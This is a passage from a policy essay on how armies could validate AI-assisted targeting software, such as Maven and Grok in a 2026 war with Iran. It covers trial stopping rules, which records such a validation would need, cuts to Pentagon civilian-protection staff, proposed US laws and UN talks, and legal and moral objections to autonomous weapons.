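The protocol also needs a rule for stopping use and an independent board with the authority to enforce it. Both arms have the same number of team-fortnights, so if the tool makes no difference, each harmful strike is equally likely to fall in either arm. The board would suspend the tool if 22 or more of the first 30 harmful strikes came from teams that had it, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A tool that doubled the number of harmful strikes would reach that threshold only 29% of the time, so the board would check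 again after 60 harmful strikes, with a threshold of 40, and after 90, with a threshold of 57. Over the three checks, the board would have roughly a four-in-five chance of suspending such a tool and a less than 2% chance of wrongly suspending one that made no difference.

If the tool contributes to even one strike on a school, a hospital or a marked aid convoy, every team should stop using it until investigators have found the cause and checked whether the same fault affects other targets on the list.

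## Who holds the data, and who must prove what?

Researchers can run a trial like the specimen protocol only if an army lets them, because the army holds most of the evidence. Outsiders often know who died but not how the attacker chose the target. Shoker and Dorsey cite Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the 2026 war, but Airwars cannot tell how many of those people died in strikes that software suggested. The Pentagon could find out for the American strikes only if its staff kept the right records.

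### The records a validation needs

| Record | Who holds it | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Strike log: time, place, weapon and intended target | The command that ran the campaign | Reveals tactics, and which ally bombed what |
| Software log: version, settings and every recommendation, including rejected ones | The command and the software company | Reveals what the system fails to detect; trade secrets |
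| Sensor video from before and after the strike | Drone units and intelligence agencies | Reveals how much the sensors can see |
| Collateral damage estimate and legal advice | Targeting staff and military lawyers | Reveals casualty cut-offs, which an enemy could exploit |
| Later investigations | The command and its civilian-harm staff | May identify informants or expose soldiers to prosecution |
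| Names of the dead and witness statements | Families, hospitals and groups such as Airwars | Witnesses may face reprisals |

The software log is the easiest of these records to keep badly. If every team uses Maven, staff will tick a box marked "AI used" for every strike, and researchers will have no strikes without AI to compare them with. Staff therefore have to record whether the software found the target, ranked it, forecast the harm or only displayed a map. They also have to keep the recommendations that officers rejected, since those show how many mistakes the officers caught.

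Some of what the public knows about AI in the Iran campaign came from a lawsuit. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, filed in a case against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the declaration, xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. These figures give the scale of the strikes, but not what Grok did for any one target or how many civilians died there.

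Armies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. For example, an enemy who learned that a system ignores bread vans would start using them. The case for withholding the coordinates of a two-year-old strike is much weaker, because people who live nearby already know where it hit.

Researchers don't always need to see the secret records. When Khan and Gopal investigated bombing in Iraq, military analysts compared the journalists' coordinates with the coalition's strike log. Airwars could give the dates and places of its Iranian incidents to a team with security clearance. The team could match them with the strike and software logs, then publish the number of strikes and the number of harmful strikes separately for targets that software nominated and targets that people found. This would be far better than dividing one organisation's count of deaths by another's count of strikes, though it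 would not be a fair test of the software because the two groups of targets would differ.

### Precedents from Afghanistan and Somalia

In 2010 the American military gave outside experts access to classified records from Afghanistan for the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, led by the Harvard scholar Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis. The military published only a summary, so other researchers could not check the analysis. They could not check Lewis's later comparison of drones and crewed aircraft either.

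The NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008 to log reports of harm and the results of its own assessments. Commanders could see which practices were killing civilians, and they tightened the rules on air strikes against houses and on shooting at cars that approached checkpoints or convoys. By the United Nations' count, international and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008 and 440 in 2010, although the war was growing. The new rules probably explain part of that fall, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much the cell contributed. In 2011, while the war was still going on, the force released figures from the cell's database to the journal *Science*.

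The African Union force in Somalia took longer to set up a similar cell. The UN Security Council supported the idea in 2012, but the cell began work only around 2015. It depended on national contingents to report their own incidents. Such a cell is of little use if contingents can withhold information, and the Council had to call on the countries that supplied the troops to cooperate. The force had already restricted mortar and artillery fire into populated parts of Mogadishu in 2011, so the cell was not the cause of any improvement that resulted from those restrictions.

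### What remains of American capacity

Until early 2025 the Pentagon was building much of what a validation would need. A 2022 plan set out 133 actions towards 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. The work included a shared database for reports of civilian harm, which the Army planned to deliver on 1 October 2025. The Army stopped funding it after developers had finished three of the five trial releases. The database would have supported three of the nine functions that Congress assigned to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's office for training, data and research on civilian harm.

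The Center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that it still had nine in July 2026. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. Across the military, the civilian protection programme shrank from just under 200 people to around two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command had 16 civilian protection staff and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the war with Iran began.

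Those numbers are too small for a serious study. Reviewing the specimen protocol's 2,600 strikes for four hours each would take 10,400 hours, or about six people working full-time for a year. Reviewing the 13,000 American strikes on Iran at the same rate would take about 29 people working full-time for a year.

Senior officers had opposed closing the programme. In early 2025 Hegseth gave the commands three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine commanders chose the staff cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The warning was a professional judgement rather than a measured effect, but officers who value lethality had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of protecting civilians.

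The inspector general also found that hiring was slow and that the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff disputed some of the findings and said the department was still meeting its legal duties. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told The Intercept (2026) that the inspector general's report made clear the department was not meeting them. The Pentagon had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires the department to maintain the Center. But in April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. Bowman and Fadel (2026) reported at the end of August, in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, that the Pentagon was still considering a partial restoration.

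The office that oversees realistic weapons testing has also shrunk, after Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. The Senate's draft defence bill would have the office check autonomous weapons, despite a proposed cut to its budget.

### What Congress and the United Nations might require

Liang reports that the Senate draft would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", which could give researchers the software log they now lack. The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could miss a great deal of civilian harm, because software can work as intended and still contribute to a bad strike, for example by correctly displaying a database entry that is seven years out of date.

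Just Security notes that few of the Senate proposals behind the draft specifically require anyone to monitor civilian harm, and that none systematically requires anyone to assess, before an AI system is used, how it might affect civilians. The House version would have the Pentagon extend its autonomous weapons directive to software that supports or materially influences decisions about force. That would cover the decision-support systems that the directive's strictest review now leaves out.

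Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a separate House bill would, for the first five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt. If staff recorded how often the second source contradicted the software, the rule would produce a running estimate of false positives. But the second source has to be independent and recent. The old database entry for the school in Minab did not come from AI, so it might have satisfied the rule.

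These requirements were still proposals in autumn 2026. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, urged Congress to put safeguards in the final defence bill. The House and Senate usually vote on a compromise text in December or January.

International rules are further away. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports 98 supporters of a binding agreement midway through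 the conference, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision-support systems.

Other governments give researchers little data. Britain has acknowledged one civilian death from its air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Netherlands took more than four years to acknowledge publicly that its aircraft had carried out a 2015 strike in Hawija, Iraq, that killed about 70 civilians. Each member of a coalition can avoid scrutiny in this way when the coalition publishes only joint figures. A group of Western countries meets to discuss civilian protection, but *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States, a co-founder, sent no delegation to the group's September meeting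 at NATO headquarters.

### Proof before use, or use before proof?

Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove, before deploying a targeting system, that they can use it lawfully, and they want that proof to be open to checking. They object to waiting for evidence of harm, which puts the burden of proof on people who cannot see the strike log.

Supporters of AI targeting can reply that waiting also leads to civilian deaths, because a tool that works could prevent some every month. Suppose strikes kill 100 civilians a month in a three-year war, and a new tool will either halve that number or raise it by half, but nobody knows which. The table gives total deaths under four policies, assuming that a year of testing or trial use correctly shows which effect the tool has.

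| Policy | If the tool halves harm | If it raises harm by half | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Use it everywhere and never measure | 1,800 | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| Test it for a year without using it, then decide | 2,400 | 3,600 | 3,000 |
| Give it to half the teams for a year, then decide | 2,100 | 3,900 | 3,000 |

If the tool is good, a year of testing leads to 600 more deaths than immediate use, so supporters are right that delay can do harm. But immediate use without measurement has a lower expected death toll than the trial only if the tool has more than an 83% chance of working. Nothing in the records from Somalia, Gaza or Iran justifies that much confidence. The possible deaths from delay are therefore a better reason to run a quick, careful trial than to skip one.

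The campaign claim also cannot be fully proven before the system is used, because it depends on how commanders behave once they have the system. A reasonable demand would be good test results before the first strike, then limited use while civilian harm is measured.

The supporters' other reply is that human targeting never had to pass such a test. Armies sent drone crews to Afghanistan without first showing that they were as safe as jet pilots, and Lewis later found that they were less safe. The complaint about a double standard is fair, but it is mainly a reason to measure people as well. One faulty software update can also repeat the same mistake in every unit that uses it, a risk that a new officer does not carry.

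The best reason to place the burden of proof on the army is that it controls access to the evidence. If critics had to prove harm, the army could win the argument by withholding the software log. Requiring the army to prove a benefit gives it a reason to keep good records and show them to others.

### Is it enough to match people?

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act (U.S. Senate, 2026) contains an unusually explicit version of the "match people" test. It would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances. To do so, the secretary would have to certify that the chance of a result "inconsistent with commander intent" was no higher than the documented error rate of trained people doing the same job under equivalent conditions. The Senate's defence bill adopts the ban but drops the waiver and its comparison with people.

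Requiring equivalent conditions is sensible, but the test measures the wrong outcome for assessing civilian harm. If a commander accepts 20 civilian deaths and the weapon causes 20, the result matches the commander's intent. The word "documented" is also a problem, because the official record in Iraq left out most of the harm that Khan and Gopal found on the ground. A weapon tested on a range, where observers see every mistake, would therefore have to beat an unrealistically good human record. If the weapon were judged by official field reports instead, it could match that record because nobody had checked the strike sites for civilian deaths.

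The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, however well or badly others perform. If crews often skip a check they had time to make, software that does equally badly is no more lawful than they are. Equal averages can also hide a legally important difference. A crew and an autonomous weapon might each harm civilians in 5 of every 100 attacks, but all of the weapon's errors might involve water tankers. A commander who knows this and sends the weapon over a road full of them cannot defend the attack by citing the average.

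Performing as well as people do is therefore a useful minimum for an army choosing between two lawful ways of carrying out the same attack, but it cannot show that either way is lawful.

### Do better tools raise the standard?

Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the legal standard for an army by making extra precautions feasible. The Pentagon gives a figure of 97% less time to validate civilian information. If checking a target used to take an hour, four analysts could now recheck 1,000 targets in one shift, a job that would have needed 125. An army with a tool that fast, if it works, would find it hard to argue that it had no time to check whether a barracks had become a school.

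The duty is limited to what is practicable in the circumstances, so a rich army with good sensors may owe civilians more checks than a poor one does. This is uncomfortable but probably right, because otherwise the best-equipped force could ignore what its own equipment shows. The duty also presupposes that the tool works, so a program that gives false reassurance about schools does not count as a precaution.

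A rising standard could also discourage armies from buying protective tools or testing them properly, since a good result would take away an excuse. Governments could reduce that temptation by requiring the tests. Better accuracy may give armies another incentive to buy and test the tools, since Central Command argued in its memo that work on civilian harm had made its strikes more accurate.

### Objections that no casualty figure answers

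Some opponents would reject an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than any human force. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies. On this view, killing someone because a sensor reading matched a target profile treats that person as an object, whereas a human attacker can at least recognise what it means to take a life and decide not to.

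Supporters reply that artillery shells and landmines offer their victims no such recognition, and that most people would rather survive than be killed by someone who had thought about the decision. This reply is strong if dignity is one good to weigh against others. Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill 10 civilians in a battle and soldiers would kill 20. Someone who gives dignity some weight might still choose the weapon, but someone who thinks machines must never make such decisions would refuse it however many civilians it would save, just as most people would refuse to let doctors kill one patient to save five.

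The objection applies less directly to decision-support systems, because a person approves each strike. But if officers approve names without examining them, the human decision is only a formality. Evidence can show how carefully officers review the names, though it cannot settle how much a human decision matters.

Accountability is a separate objection. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine. Existing law holds commanders and states responsible, as Just Security points out, but it is harder to identify the person responsible when flawed data, software and hurried staff all contribute to the harm, as they may have at Minab.

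Better records would help with accountability, which a lower death toll would not. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make a named commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements, and a log could show what that commander knew and who could have stopped the attack. Records would not settle the moral question of whether it is fair to blame a commander for a choice that a weapon made later, in circumstances the commander could not foresee. Governments that think it is unfair, or that accept the dignity objection as an absolute rule, can refuse autonomous weapons without waiting for trial results.
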